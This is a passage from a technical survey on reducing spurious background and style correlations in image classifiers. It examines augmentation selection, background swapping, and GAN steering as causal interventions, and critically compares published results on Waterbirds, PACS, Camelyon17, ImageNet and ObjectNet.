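However, hue may have been selected partly by chance. The two training sets differ only in how often colour matches the label. After accounting for the wrong labels, colour agrees with the digit itself in 65% of the images in one set and 70% in the other. If the sets are equally large, the best possible classifier can therefore identify an image's source only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In Ilse and colleagues' test, accuracy was about 50% under every transformation. Differences that small make it hard to rank ten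 transformations, and one of the two selected, shifting the digit, doesn't affect its colour.

On PACS, the algorithm selected brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The source classifier still recognised the style of the transformed pictures in 96 to 97% of cases, so the gain came from weakening some style features while others remained visible. The gain was largest for sketches, which are black lines on white. Accuracy on them rose from 54.1% to 72.2% when the network trained on randomly recoloured paintings, cartoons and photographs, presumably because it could no longer rely on colour. On the other three styles, the method averaged 75.8%, compared with 71.4% for ERM, but two rival methods averaged 76.1% and 77.1%, so its overall lead depends on the sketches. All the PACS results come from AlexNet, a 2012 network design, and don't show how much a modern network would gain.

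Ilse and colleagues also trained networks with every transformation on the list at once. Accuracy was 25.4% lower than with the selected transformations on the rotated digits, 8.7% lower on the coloured digits and 16.1% lower on PACS. On the rotated digits and PACS, it was also lower than with no augmentation.

Random rotation alone caused a drastic drop in performance on PACS. A rotated dog is still a dog, so the label remains correct. But dogs in pictures usually stand upright, and Ilse and colleagues argue that a network uses this to recognise them. This example shows that the common rule that augmentation should preserve the label isn't strict enough, because a transformation can leave the label correct and still remove evidence for it.

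A stronger transformation hides more of the environment but is also more likely to damage the label features. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2024) describes a scheme that chooses between a weak, safe transformation and a stronger, more varied one.

### Hiding the environment without hiding the label

The selection algorithm never checks whether the label is still recognisable. A transformation that turned every picture black would make the source classifier fail completely. Less obvious failures can happen whenever label and environment are correlated, because the classifier can then use the animal to predict the ground, so a transformation that obscures the animal can also lower the classifier's accuracy.

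Take the earlier example in which 95% of cows and camels stand on their usual ground and the outline matches the animal 80% of the time. Suppose one transformation hides the ground perfectly and leaves the outline alone. A classifier that tries to recognise the environment can still infer the ground from the outline, and it will be right in

$$0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.05=77\%$$

of the pictures. If another transformation hides both the ground and the outline, the figure falls to 50%. The algorithm would therefore select the transformation that makes the animals unrecognisable.

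Measuring label accuracy as well doesn't fully solve this. Label accuracy on the training sources should fall when the shortcut disappears, in this example from 95% to 80%, but in a real dataset nobody knows in advance how far it should fall. A better remedy would be to weight the images so that each animal is equally common on each ground before training the source classifier. The outline would then carry no information about the ground, and hiding the ground alone would reduce the source classifier's accuracy to 50%. But a researcher with enough images in every group to do this might not need augmentation.

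Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to confirm that a transformation changes all of the environment features and none of the label features. They expect a transformation to help when it removes more of the spurious correlation than of the evidence for the label. They raise a similar objection to rival methods that make a network's internal features look alike in every source, and such penalties have the same problem on unweighted Waterbirds.

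Hiding an image's source can be a mistake even if the transformation leaves the main object untouched, because habitat is evidence of which animal is present. For example, wild African elephants are very unlikely to appear in Guatemala. Gao and colleagues call background features robust if they are useful at any camera, as signs of habitat are, and spurious if they don't help in a new place, as with the number of trees in the old background. They recommend randomising only the spurious features.

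Their medical example is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in small patches of tissue images from several hospitals. Colour differs between hospitals because of how they stain and scan the tissue. The patients also differ: most of those in two of the three training hospitals have an earlier stage of breast cancer, whereas nearly half of those in the third have a later stage. The stage is related to visible features of the tumour, so those features vary between hospitals. A transformation that hid every clue to the hospital would have to hide these features too, and one that did so by distorting the shape of the cells would lose information that a pathologist needs. Varying only the two dyes raised accuracy in unseen hospitals from a previous best of 75.3% to 90.5%.

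Gao and colleagues also explain why a hospital can't fix the problem by supplying more images. In their model, the spurious features are unrelated to the label across all possible hospitals, and the correlation arises because the training set includes so few hospitals. Three hospitals provide only three combinations of colouring and patients, however many slides each one scans. For linear models, they prove that ordinary training generalises poorly when there are fewer training sources than source-dependent features. Randomising the spurious features leaves fewer source-dependent features, so the model can learn from fewer sources. Randomising all source-dependent features also solves that problem, but discards the robust ones.

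This changes which environment features are worth intervening on. In the cow and camel graph, everything that $E$ causes is a candidate for randomising. In Gao and colleagues' account, a researcher first has to decide which links will hold in new places. A source classifier can't identify them, because both kinds of feature help it recognise the source.

### Random transformations as instruments

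Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, start from a different kind of knowledge. Their method doesn't require a list of the features that the environment causes. It requires knowing which changes to an image leave the correct answer unchanged. Their model is

$$X := \tau(Y,C,N_X),\qquad Y := f(X)+\varepsilon(C)+N_Y,$$

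where $C$ is a hidden confounder, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are noise, and $f$ is the effect of the image on the outcome. The aim is to learn $f$. ERM gives a biased estimate because $C$ influences both image and outcome.

Let $G$ be the random setting of a transformation, such as an angle of rotation. The transformation is outcome-invariant if $f(Gx)=f(x)$ for every image $x$ and every value of $G$. Suppose the process that produces the images included such a transformation, so that $X := G\tau(Y,C,N_X)$. The outcomes would have been the same, because the transformation doesn't change the value of $f$, so the augmented data have the same distribution as data from the altered process. In this sense, augmentation is a soft intervention on the whole input.

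The model's arrow from image to outcome fits better when $Y$ is an annotation or a measurement taken from the image. In the cow and camel graph, the label causes the image, and repainting a photograph can't change which animal stood in front of the camera. Akbar and colleagues apply the model to Colored MNIST by treating the data as a loop. The digit in the image determines the true label, which is flipped in a quarter of cases. The resulting label influences the colour, which becomes part of the image. The loop settles after a few steps because the true label doesn't depend on colour.

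For linear models with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, they prove that outcome-invariant augmentation never increases the error in estimating $f$. It reduces the error only if it varies the spurious features. Rotating coloured digits, for example, does not change their colour. So the researcher still needs some idea of which features are spurious, unless she tries many transformations in the hope that some of them vary those features.

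The second part of the work uses an idea from economics called an instrument. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether tutoring improves exam marks, but motivated pupils are more likely both to seek tutoring and to get good marks. If the school gives out places by lottery, the lottery is an instrument because it affects who gets tutoring, is unrelated to motivation, and can influence marks only through the tutoring. The researcher can then find the effect of tutoring by comparing the marks of winners and losers, without measuring motivation.

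The random setting $G$ resembles the lottery. It changes the image, it is unrelated to the confounder because a program draws it, and it can reach the outcome only through the image. But the outcome doesn't respond to it, by assumption. The comparison therefore shows only that a correct predictor shouldn't respond to $G$ either, which many predictors satisfy, including one that gives the same answer for every image. Akbar and colleagues call $G$ "IV-like", after the usual abbreviation for instrumental variable, and add the ordinary training error to narrow the choice. With squared error, their estimator minimises

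$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y-\mathbb{E}[h(GX)\mid G]\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y-h(GX)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h$ is the predictor and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the ordinary error. The inner average in the first term is the mean prediction over all images that received the same transformation. The term is smallest when this mean is the same for every transformation, so it penalises predictors whose answers shift with $G$.

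The linear example shows the effect. If $H_E$ is the only feature and the added noise has variance $s^2$, the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)}.$$

With weak noise of variance 1, plain augmentation leaves a coefficient of 0.5. Adding the new term with $\alpha=0.1$ reduces it to 0.08, as if the noise had eleven times the variance. Akbar and colleagues prove more generally that, in their linear model, the estimator acts like training against the worst transformation from a wider range than the one used. A researcher could get much of the benefit of a strong transformation while applying only a mild one to the images.

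The experiments support the claims about augmentation more clearly than those about the added term. In simulations with 2,048 samples, augmentation brought the estimate closer to the true effect, and the added term brought it closer still. The added term lost its advantage over plain augmentation when the transformations varied the data very little or very much, and a very small $\alpha$ also gave worse results.

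In a test with real measurements, a laptop screen displayed images of three by three pixels. A webcam recorded the images, and a light sensor converted the brightness into a voltage, which was the outcome to predict. A hidden variable controlled two small lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor, which created a spurious correlation between image and voltage. The table gives the average error over 12 datasets, on a scale where 0 means the method found the true effect. The ranges cover three ways of choosing $\alpha$.

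| Transformation | ERM | Augmentation | Augmentation with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and flips | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.64–0.66 |
| All of them | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.57 |

Augmentation reduced the error in every row. The added term clearly helped only with Gaussian noise, and the standard errors of about 0.08 are larger than most of the differences between the last two columns. Akbar and colleagues conclude that their estimator dominates plain augmentation, but these figures don't establish that. On Colored MNIST, they made only small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation again did much better than ERM, and the best version of their estimator did best overall.

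Akbar and colleagues advise using outcome-invariant transformations generously because, in their theory, these can't make the estimate worse. The PACS results are a reason for caution, since random rotations severely reduced accuracy even though rotating a dog leaves the correct answer unchanged. The theorem concerns how well a linear model recovers $f$ from unlimited data, whereas the PACS test measured how well a network with a few thousand training images recognised dogs that were mostly upright. A network that has to recognise dogs at every angle must learn more from the same pictures, and it can't rely on their usual upright position, which would have been a useful clue in all four styles.

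## Cutting out objects and changing their backgrounds

A hue shift that turns grass into sand also recolours the cow standing on it. To change the ground alone, a program has to know which pixels show the cow. Methods that cut out the object and change its background usually work as follows:

1. Find the object's mask, which marks the part of the image that shows the object.
2. Cut the object out and fill the hole it leaves behind.
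3. Draw a background for each object at random, regardless of the object's label.
4. Paste the object onto the new background.
5. Train a classifier on the resulting pictures, each with the label of its object.

Only the random draw removes an arrow from the causal graph, namely $E \to H_E$. The other arrows stay, and each animal keeps its appearance and label.

Masking relies on the label features being inside the object's outline and the environment features being outside it. Filling the hole left by the old object keeps parts of that object, such as half a cow, from appearing beside a pasted camel. Pasting replaces the camera, which is the function $r$ in the structural equations, so the new picture lacks anything a camera would have recorded where the animal meets the ground, such as a shadow.

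### Masks from 287 hand-labelled images

Drawing an exact outline around every object in a training set takes a lot of work. Roder and Schweighofer's method, automated background swapping, avoids most of it. They divided Waterbirds images into 16 by 16 patches, and one person marked the patches that contained the bird in 287 images, about 6% of the training set. This took a little over four hours, or roughly 50 seconds per image. They then trained a small network, the detector, to find the birds in all the other training images.

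The detector estimates how likely each patch is to show part of the bird. The method includes a patch in the cut-out bird only if this estimate exceeds a high threshold, to avoid copying much of the old background. It uses a lower threshold to remove patches from the background, because a leftover wing could lead the infilling network to generate more of the bird. This network, AOT-GAN, is a generative model that fills in missing parts of images. Before pasting the bird, the method randomly rotates, resizes and shifts it.

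If the environment of each image is recorded, the program can pick an environment at random and then a background that shows it. Roder and Schweighofer assume the environment isn't recorded, so their program picks a class at random and takes the background from an image of that class. This choice doesn't depend on the bird about to be pasted, so the new background is independent of the bird's label. In Waterbirds, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land, so choosing by class puts land behind half of the birds. Drawing from all backgrounds equally would put land behind 74% of them.

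All three ways of drawing backgrounds break the correlation, and they worked about equally well. Worst-group accuracy was between 93.0% and 93.8% with the full training set and between 91.7% and 92.2% without counterexample images.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Roder and Schweighofer compared their method with several others, first on the full Waterbirds training set and then without its 240 counterexample images. Among these others, only the method from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) also uses masks.

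| Worst-group accuracy (%) | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Without the counterexamples, background swapping lost less than a point of accuracy and scored 13 points higher than the older mask-based method. The reweighting methods had no counterexamples left to give more weight to. Heavy augmentation (blending images, exchanging patches between them and changing their colours) more than halved ERM's accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it makes the network rely more on the background.

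The counterexamples still had some influence on the experiment that removed them. Roder and Schweighofer tuned all methods with the full training set, partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, and kept the same settings when they removed the counterexamples. A hospital that has never scanned a tumour patient on its second machine couldn't tune its method this way. They also drew the hand-labelled images at random from the full training set. If they used the same 287 images in both experiments, about 14 were counterexamples, although only the detector would have learned from them.

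When they replaced the classifier with a vision transformer, background swapping still reached 89.8% without counterexamples, while Chang and colleagues' method fell to 45.5%. They didn't retune either method for the new network, which may have hurt the method with more losses to balance.

### Training on backgrounds without the object

Chang and colleagues make two altered versions of each training image. One keeps the object and changes the background. The other keeps the background and removes the object, and they call it counterfactual because a person would no longer give it the old label. The total loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

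$$-\log P(y\mid x)\;-\;\log P(y\mid x_{\text{new background}})\;-\;\log\big(1-P(y\mid x_{\text{object removed}})\big).$$

The last term penalises a network for predicting "waterbird" after the bird has been removed. Suppose a network uses only the background and gives "waterbird" a probability of $p$ whenever the image contains water. For a waterbird on water, the first and last terms add up to $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p$ is one half. To reduce these two terms further, the network has to use the bird. The minimum is at one half because both terms have equal weight, and Roder and Schweighofer object that extra losses can be hard to balance in practice.

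With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the last term on its own would teach the network that an empty lake shows a landbird. Chang and colleagues tried instead training the network to give all classes equal probability when no object is present, but found that this did little to remove the spurious correlation.

In their own Waterbirds experiments, the network's accuracy on birds in front of the opposite background was 76.1% with ordinary training. Adding images with random noise as the background raised it to 80.7%, and adding images with the bird removed instead raised it to 85.6%. Adding both raised it to 89.6%, but accuracy on birds in front of their usual background fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

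Removing an object can also leave a clue, because a cow-shaped patch of painted-in grass still shows that a cow was there. Chang and colleagues therefore removed a rectangle around the object instead of its exact outline in an experiment with nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. Background swapping largely avoids this problem, because the filled hole ends up behind a randomly chosen object whose label is unrelated to the hole's shape.

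### Generated dogs and vehicles

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dog-breed pictures that Roder and Schweighofer used alongside Waterbirds. A text-to-image model generated the dogs in six settings, such as snow, beach and jungle. None of the methods Lynch and colleagues tested exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version. Roder and Schweighofer generated their vehicle pictures in a similar way, with four settings.

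They also tested three large pretrained models zero-shot, meaning without training them on any of these datasets. CLIP compares an image with the class names and picks the best match. Qwen3-VL answers questions about images, and they told it to ignore the background. SAM 3 marks whatever a text prompt names, so they used the class whose mask covered the largest area as its prediction.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Chang and colleagues | Background swapping | CLIP | Qwen3-VL | SAM 3 |
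|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 93.3 | 88.9 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 59.9 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 70.4 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, hard | 74.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, easy | 89.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 85.7 | 59.7 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, medium | 77.8 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 51.2 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 66.7 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 64.0 |
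| Vehicles, many-to-many | 87.5 | 87.2 | – | – | – |
| Waterbirds | 79.1 | 92.2 | 31.5 | 70.6 | 38.0 |

The Waterbirds figures for the two trained methods are those without counterexamples. Background swapping beat ERM by between 10 and 38 points on five of the six dog tests and matched it on the easiest. On the vehicles, it raised accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. Its large lead over Chang and colleagues on Waterbirds did not carry over, however. The two methods were within about three points of each other on five of the seven generated tests. (The names of the many-to-many difficulty levels differ between Lynch and colleagues' paper and their code, and the table follows the code.)

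To imitate hand-made patch labels for the dogs and vehicles, Roder and Schweighofer had SAM 3 mark the objects, then reduced its masks for 400 images to coarse patches. They point out that someone who already has good masks for every image doesn't need to train a detector. On the vehicles, using full masks instead of the detector raised worst-group accuracy to 90.1%.

CLIP did better than every trained method on three of the six dog tests, but on Waterbirds it did worse than ERM trained without any counterexamples. CLIP had never trained on Waterbirds, so its reliance on the background must have come from its earlier training. The class names may be part of the cause, since web images with "waterbird" in the caption probably show water. Qwen3-VL got 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, but considerably less without that instruction. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the better results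 on dogs to the models' training data, which contains many dog pictures and no strong link between breed and setting.

### What a bad mask does

The detector's masks are coarse, and marking too little of the bird does more harm than marking too much. Roder and Schweighofer trained detectors on deliberately loose labels, which marked any patch containing at least one pixel of bird, and on deliberately strict labels, which marked only patches that the bird filled. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with the loose labels but sharply with the strict ones.

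A loose mask leaves a rim of the old background around the bird. The rim is a clue to the label, because it shows water around most waterbirds, but it's a weak clue compared with an entirely new background. A tight mask cuts off parts of the bird that may distinguish it from other birds. Dividing the images into only 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 patches also lowered worst-group accuracy substantially.

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, found the same asymmetry when they expanded and shrank masks for photographs of 200 kinds of object. They conclude that remnants of the original background do no harm. Their test of this is less convincing than worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because it used ordinary photographs. Most objects in those are still in their usual surroundings, so a network that relied on the rim of old background would lose no accuracy.

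Nauen and colleagues also applied cutting and pasting to almost all of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. For each image, an existing segmentation model proposes up to three masks based on the class name and more general terms, such as "horse" for a sorrel. Six classifiers then help choose the best mask, favouring one where they recognise the cut-out object on plain grey but don't recognise it in the filled background. The selection also penalises large cut-outs. Preparing the dataset takes about 240 GPU-hours on high-end hardware, and researchers can reuse the cut-outs and backgrounds in any number of training runs.

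The researchers started from simple pasting and added their changes one at a time, measuring accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same network without any pasting got 79.1%.

| Training pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Objects pasted onto photographs that still show their own objects | 31.6 |
| With more variation in object size | 43.0 |
| With the old objects removed and the holes filled | 68.7 |
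| With unaltered photographs mixed in | 81.2 |
| With softened edges | 81.3 |
| Without backgrounds that are mostly infill | 81.4 |

Filling the holes added 25.7 points here, whereas Roder and Schweighofer found that infilling hardly matters. But Nauen and colleagues compared backgrounds with and without the old object, while Roder and Schweighofer always removed the object and varied only what filled the hole. AOT-GAN beat simpler fillings by about two points of worst-group accuracy, and even filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining pixels came close. Plain grey and random noise did worst. It therefore seems important to remove the old object, but not to make the filled area look real.

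Mixing in unaltered photographs also added 12.5 points. These photographs restore some of the original correlation between object and background, but the cow and camel calculation showed that randomising only part of the data can be enough to make shape a better predictor than background.

### Shadows, light and features on the object

An object pasted onto a new background has no shadow or reflection there, and these are hard to add convincingly. *ObjectDrop* (2024) describes a network that learned from 2,500 counterfactual examples to remove an object together with its shadow and reflection. These examples were too few to train a network to insert objects, so the researchers ran the removal network on a large collection of photographs, then pasted each object back without its shadow or reflection. This gave them 350,000 images for training the insertion network, with the original photographs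 as the target outputs.

Neither Roder and Schweighofer nor Nauen and colleagues add shadows. If every pasted object lacks a shadow, the classifier can't use the missing shadow to predict the label, though it might use other traces of editing. It still trains on pictures unlike those it will later classify, which may be one reason mixing in real photographs helped so much.

Pasted objects can also be the wrong size for their surroundings or appear in impossible places, such as a cow in a tree. Roder and Schweighofer list this as a limitation of their method. In the ImageNet experiment, wider variation in size improved accuracy, so implausible sizes may not matter much for recognising most objects. But if two species differed mainly in size, random resizing would remove evidence for the label, just as rotation did for upright dogs.

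Light is a harder problem because it falls on the object as well as the ground. A bird photographed in the glare of open water keeps that glare when a program pastes it into a forest, and a network could still infer the old surroundings from the bird. Changing the background cannot break a correlation between the environment and the object's own appearance. This is also true of a scanner, which affects the pixels of a tumour as much as the tissue around it, and of the bears whose fur colour depends on where they live.

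Chang and colleagues suggest a way to extend their method to such cases. If blue is correlated with a label, for example, a researcher can recolour the objects at random and add blue images without the object's shape as examples that should not get that label. But this requires knowing that blue is the problem, whereas with masks a researcher can change everything outside the object without knowing which part of the background is spurious.

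### Pasted tests and unedited photographs

The Waterbirds test images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and so are the training images used in background swapping. Both lack natural shadows, and in both the light on the bird is unrelated to the scene behind it. Waterbirds therefore hardly measures how much training on pasted images harms a classifier. Chang and colleagues saw this problem in their ImageNet experiment, where two of the test sets showed objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes. They excluded a variant that makes its training images in the same way because it would have had an "unfair advantage".

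The dogs and vehicles are a fairer test in this respect, because the image model generated each scene as a whole. The gains over ERM show that the benefit of background swapping doesn't depend entirely on using pasted test images. But both datasets are synthetic, and Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one such benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task at hand.

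The benchmarks most similar to wildlife monitoring use unedited photographs from motion-triggered cameras. Chang and colleagues tested their method on photographs of this kind that Beery and colleagues had collected in the American Southwest. They measured how well the classifier's scores separated the species at new locations, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training gave 70.2%, and replacing backgrounds with pieces of other photographs gave 70.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The best combination of altered images gave 72.3%. Removing animals from images and also penalising the network for sensitivity to pixels outside the box drawn around the animal gave 74.0%.

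Gao and colleagues got clearer gains on a larger collection with 243 training cameras. They measured macro F1, which combines the share of a species' images that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The score is averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training images | Macro F1 at new cameras (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30.2 |
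| Animals pasted onto backgrounds from any camera | 34.7 |
| Animals pasted only onto backgrounds from cameras that recorded the species | 36.5 |

The most successful version is only a partial intervention, because it is designed to keep the habitat as a clue to the species. Pasting also raised CLIP's score from 43.5% to 45.5% when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these images.

On ImageNet, Nauen and colleagues found the opposite. Backgrounds from any class gave 81.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for backgrounds from the object's own class. The results probably differ because ImageNet objects are usually large and clear enough to recognise without background cues.

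Swapping backgrounds improves accuracy even on ordinary photographs, which is surprising because the correlation between object and background still holds there, and a classifier that ignores it should lose some accuracy. Variation in the objects' position and size accounts for only part of the gain. On the smaller dataset with 200 classes, where position and size varied in every case, accuracy was 69.9% when each object stayed on its own filled background and 77.5% when backgrounds came from any class. New combinations of object and background seem to help the network learn the objects themselves, and this can outweigh the loss of the shortcut.

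Nauen and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs that are unusually hard to classify, and one vision transformer gained 16 points. On CounterAnimal, their method narrowed the performance gap between animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist app, including polar bears on grass.

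CounterAnimal doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because it doesn't show the same animals on different backgrounds. A polar bear on grass may also be in a different pose or further from the camera. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that spurious backgrounds alone can't explain CLIP models' accuracy gaps on this dataset. Better accuracy on photographs with uncommon backgrounds is still useful, but it doesn't prove that the network has stopped relying on the background.

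*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) provides a closer real-world counterpart to Waterbirds without counterexamples. It selects CounterAnimal photographs so that each of two similar animals appears in only one setting during training, such as ptarmigans in snow and prairie chickens in grass. The test includes the reverse pairings, and all the photographs are unedited. Roder and Schweighofer did not test background swapping on photographs of this kind, so its 92.2% on Waterbirds is a result for images of birds pasted onto backgrounds.

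## Generating the missing scenes with image models

A cow cut from a pasture photo and pasted onto sand casts no shadow, and its lighting still matches the pasture. A generative model, which learns from a collection of images to produce new ones, can create the cow, the ground and the lighting together. But if most of the cows in that collection stand on pasture, most of the generated cows will too.

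Someone who asks a perfect generator for cows gets images from

$$P(X\mid Y=\text{cow})=\sum_{e}P(E=e\mid Y=\text{cow})\,P(X\mid Y=\text{cow},E=e).$$

The factor $P(E=e\mid Y=\text{cow})$ preserves the correlation between animal and ground in the original photographs. If 95% of the photographed cows stand on pasture, so do 95% of the generated ones, however many there are. To imitate an intervention, a researcher has to replace this factor with a distribution $Q(e)$ that is the same for cows and camels. The generator therefore needs an input that controls the ground, which the researcher must set independently of the label. The generator must also produce convincing images of animals on ground where they rarely or never appear in its own training data.

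Mao and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, giving each of the ten digits its own two background colours. They trained a variational autoencoder, which generates an image from a class and a short list of random numbers, and then trained classifiers on its output alone. They trained one classifier on sampled images and another on images for which they also shifted the random numbers along two main directions of variation, by random amounts from the same range for every digit.

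| Training images | Accuracy with the old colours (%) | Accuracy without the correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 99.5 | 8.3 |
| Sampled from the generator | 59.9 | 11.3 |
| Generated with random shifts | 58.5 | 29.6 |

Sampling produced no new colours, and the resulting classifier did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The random shifts did produce new colours and nearly tripled accuracy to 29.6%, which is still poor for handwritten digits. Both generators also greatly lowered accuracy where the old colours still applied, so their digits were evidently weak imitations of the real ones.

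### Steering a generative adversarial network

For photographs, Mao and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other: one generates images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs. BigGAN turns random numbers $h_0$ and a class $y$ into an image $G(h_0,y)$. It has no input labelled "background" or "viewpoint", so the researchers looked for such controls inside the network, using an existing method called GANSpace:

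1. Find the principal directions of a hidden layer, which are the directions along which its values vary most from image to image. Many of them correspond to visible changes such as zoom, viewpoint or background.
2. Choose a class and random numbers $h_0$, and compute the hidden values $h_i$.
3. Pick one of the top 60 directions, $r_j$, and a random step $s'$, and move the hidden values to $h_i^{*}=h_i+\sigma s' r_j-\mu$, where $\sigma$ is the spread along that direction and $\mu$ is an offset.
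4. Use regression to find an input $h_0^{*}$ that would lead to the new hidden values, and generate $G(h_0^{*},y)$.

The same direction has roughly the same visible effect in every class, so teapots and ladles don't need separate controls. Step 3 makes the method causal by drawing the random steps from the same distribution for every class.

This steering adds noise to the environment features but doesn't replace them. An image of a cow starts with the background BigGAN usually gives cows and moves a random distance from there, which weakens the correlation between object and environment but may not remove it. The researchers also chose the range of steps by eye to keep the images looking realistic, which limits how far the environment can change. The method also doesn't guarantee that a direction leaves the object's features unchanged.

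To measure how much correlation needed removing, they trained a network to estimate the steps from a generated image, then applied it to real ImageNet photographs. The estimated steps alone predicted an object's class up to eight times as well as chance. They note that this is a lower bound on the correlation, because a GAN may capture only some of the variation in viewpoint and background.

Steering works on generated images, but most of the training data are photographs. The researchers first tried to find the random numbers that would make BigGAN reproduce a given photograph, but the results didn't match the originals well enough. They then used style transfer, which keeps the content of one image and applies the colours and textures of another. In one example, they steered a generated picture of a bagel towards a white background, then transferred that change to a photograph of a hook.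 Style transfer can alter backgrounds, but it can't rotate the hook.

### A bound on the causal effect

Mao and colleagues justify the method with a causal graph that differs from the one for cows and camels.

```
   C  ---------------->  Y
   |                     ^
   v                     |
   Z  ------>  X  -------+
               ^
               |
               F
```

$Z$ stands for nuisances such as background and viewpoint, and $F$ for whatever generates the object's own features. The label $Y$ is an annotation, caused by the image $X$. The quantity of interest is $P(y\mid do(x))$, the probability of label $y$ if someone sets the image to $x$, regardless of the circumstances that usually produce such an image. In the cow and camel graph, where the label causes the image, this quantity would equal $P(y)$.

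Observational data alone cannot determine $P(y\mid do(x))$ in this graph, but they do limit it:

$$P(x,y)\ \le\ P(y\mid do(x))\ \le\ P(x,y)+1-P(x).$$

The image $x$ occurs anyway in a share $P(x)$ of cases, and there the label is known. In the remaining cases, setting the image to $x$ might always lead to label $y$ or never, which gives the two ends of the interval. For data that someone has generated with an intervention $z$ on some of the nuisances, the researchers derive the same bound with $P(x\mid z)$ in place of $P(x)$:

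$$P(x,y\mid z)\ \le\ P(y\mid do(x))\ \le\ P(x,y\mid z)+1-P(x\mid z).$$

The width of the interval is $1-P(x\mid z)$. They conclude that the better of two interventions is the one that makes $x$ more probable.

Suppose that $P(\text{cow}\mid x)$ is 0.9 and $P(\text{camel}\mid x)$ is 0.1. If $P(x\mid z)$ is 0.2, the interval for "cow" runs from 0.18 to 0.98 and the one for "camel" from 0.02 to 0.82, so either could be the more probable label. If $P(x\mid z)$ is 0.6, the intervals are 0.54 to 0.94 and 0.06 to 0.46, which don't overlap, so "cow" must be the more probable label.

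A value of 0.6 would mean that one exact image made up 60% of the data. In any real collection, the probability of a particular image is close to zero, so each interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1 and rules out practically nothing. The researchers estimated $\log P(x\mid z)$ from the similarity between generated and real images, and their best setting scored −5.162. Even if that score were the natural logarithm of a true probability, the probability would be about 0.006 and the interval about 0.994 wide.

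The proof also assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same under both interventions. The interval then contains $P(y\mid x)$ whatever the intervention, so the bound can never show that a classifier's ordinary prediction is wrong. The images $x$ in the estimate come from ImageNet's validation photographs, which contain the usual correlations. An intervention that produced many images of cows on sand might break the correlation better but score worse, because few validation photographs look like that.

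The bound can therefore rank interventions by how well their images cover ordinary photographs, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on those images has learned a causal relationship. Accuracy rose with the score in the experiments, but the stronger interventions also started from more distinct images (50 per class at the weak setting, 500 at the medium and 1,000 at the strong), so variety may explain part of the rise.

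A second theorem shows that in linear models, randomising only some of the nuisances is enough to find the effect. The calculation uses the random steps as an instrument, like the school lottery for tutoring places, and divides their effect on the label by their effect on the image. But a generated image keeps the class the researcher requested, whatever the step, so the steps have no effect on the label and the calculation would return zero.

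### What steering added on ObjectNet

Mao and colleagues tested their classifiers on ObjectNet, where rooms and object positions were assigned at random. The figures are for ResNet-152 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Standard augmentation means random cropping and flipping.

| Training images | Standard augmentation (%) | With rotation and colour changes added (%) |
|---|---|---|
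| ImageNet | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| ImageNet and sampled GAN images | 33.2 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet, blended in pairs (Mixup) | 34.3 | 38.6 |
| ImageNet and steered GAN images | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| The same, with transfer to photographs | 34.7 | 39.4 |

The rise from 30.0% to 34.7% overstates what steering achieved. Every method except plain ImageNet training trained the finished network for another 40 epochs (passes through the data), which may account for part of the gain. A network given the same extra training with sampled GAN images reached 33.2%. The paper's headline gain is over nine points, from 30.0% to 39.4%, but rotation and colour changes account for more than seven of those points without any GAN.

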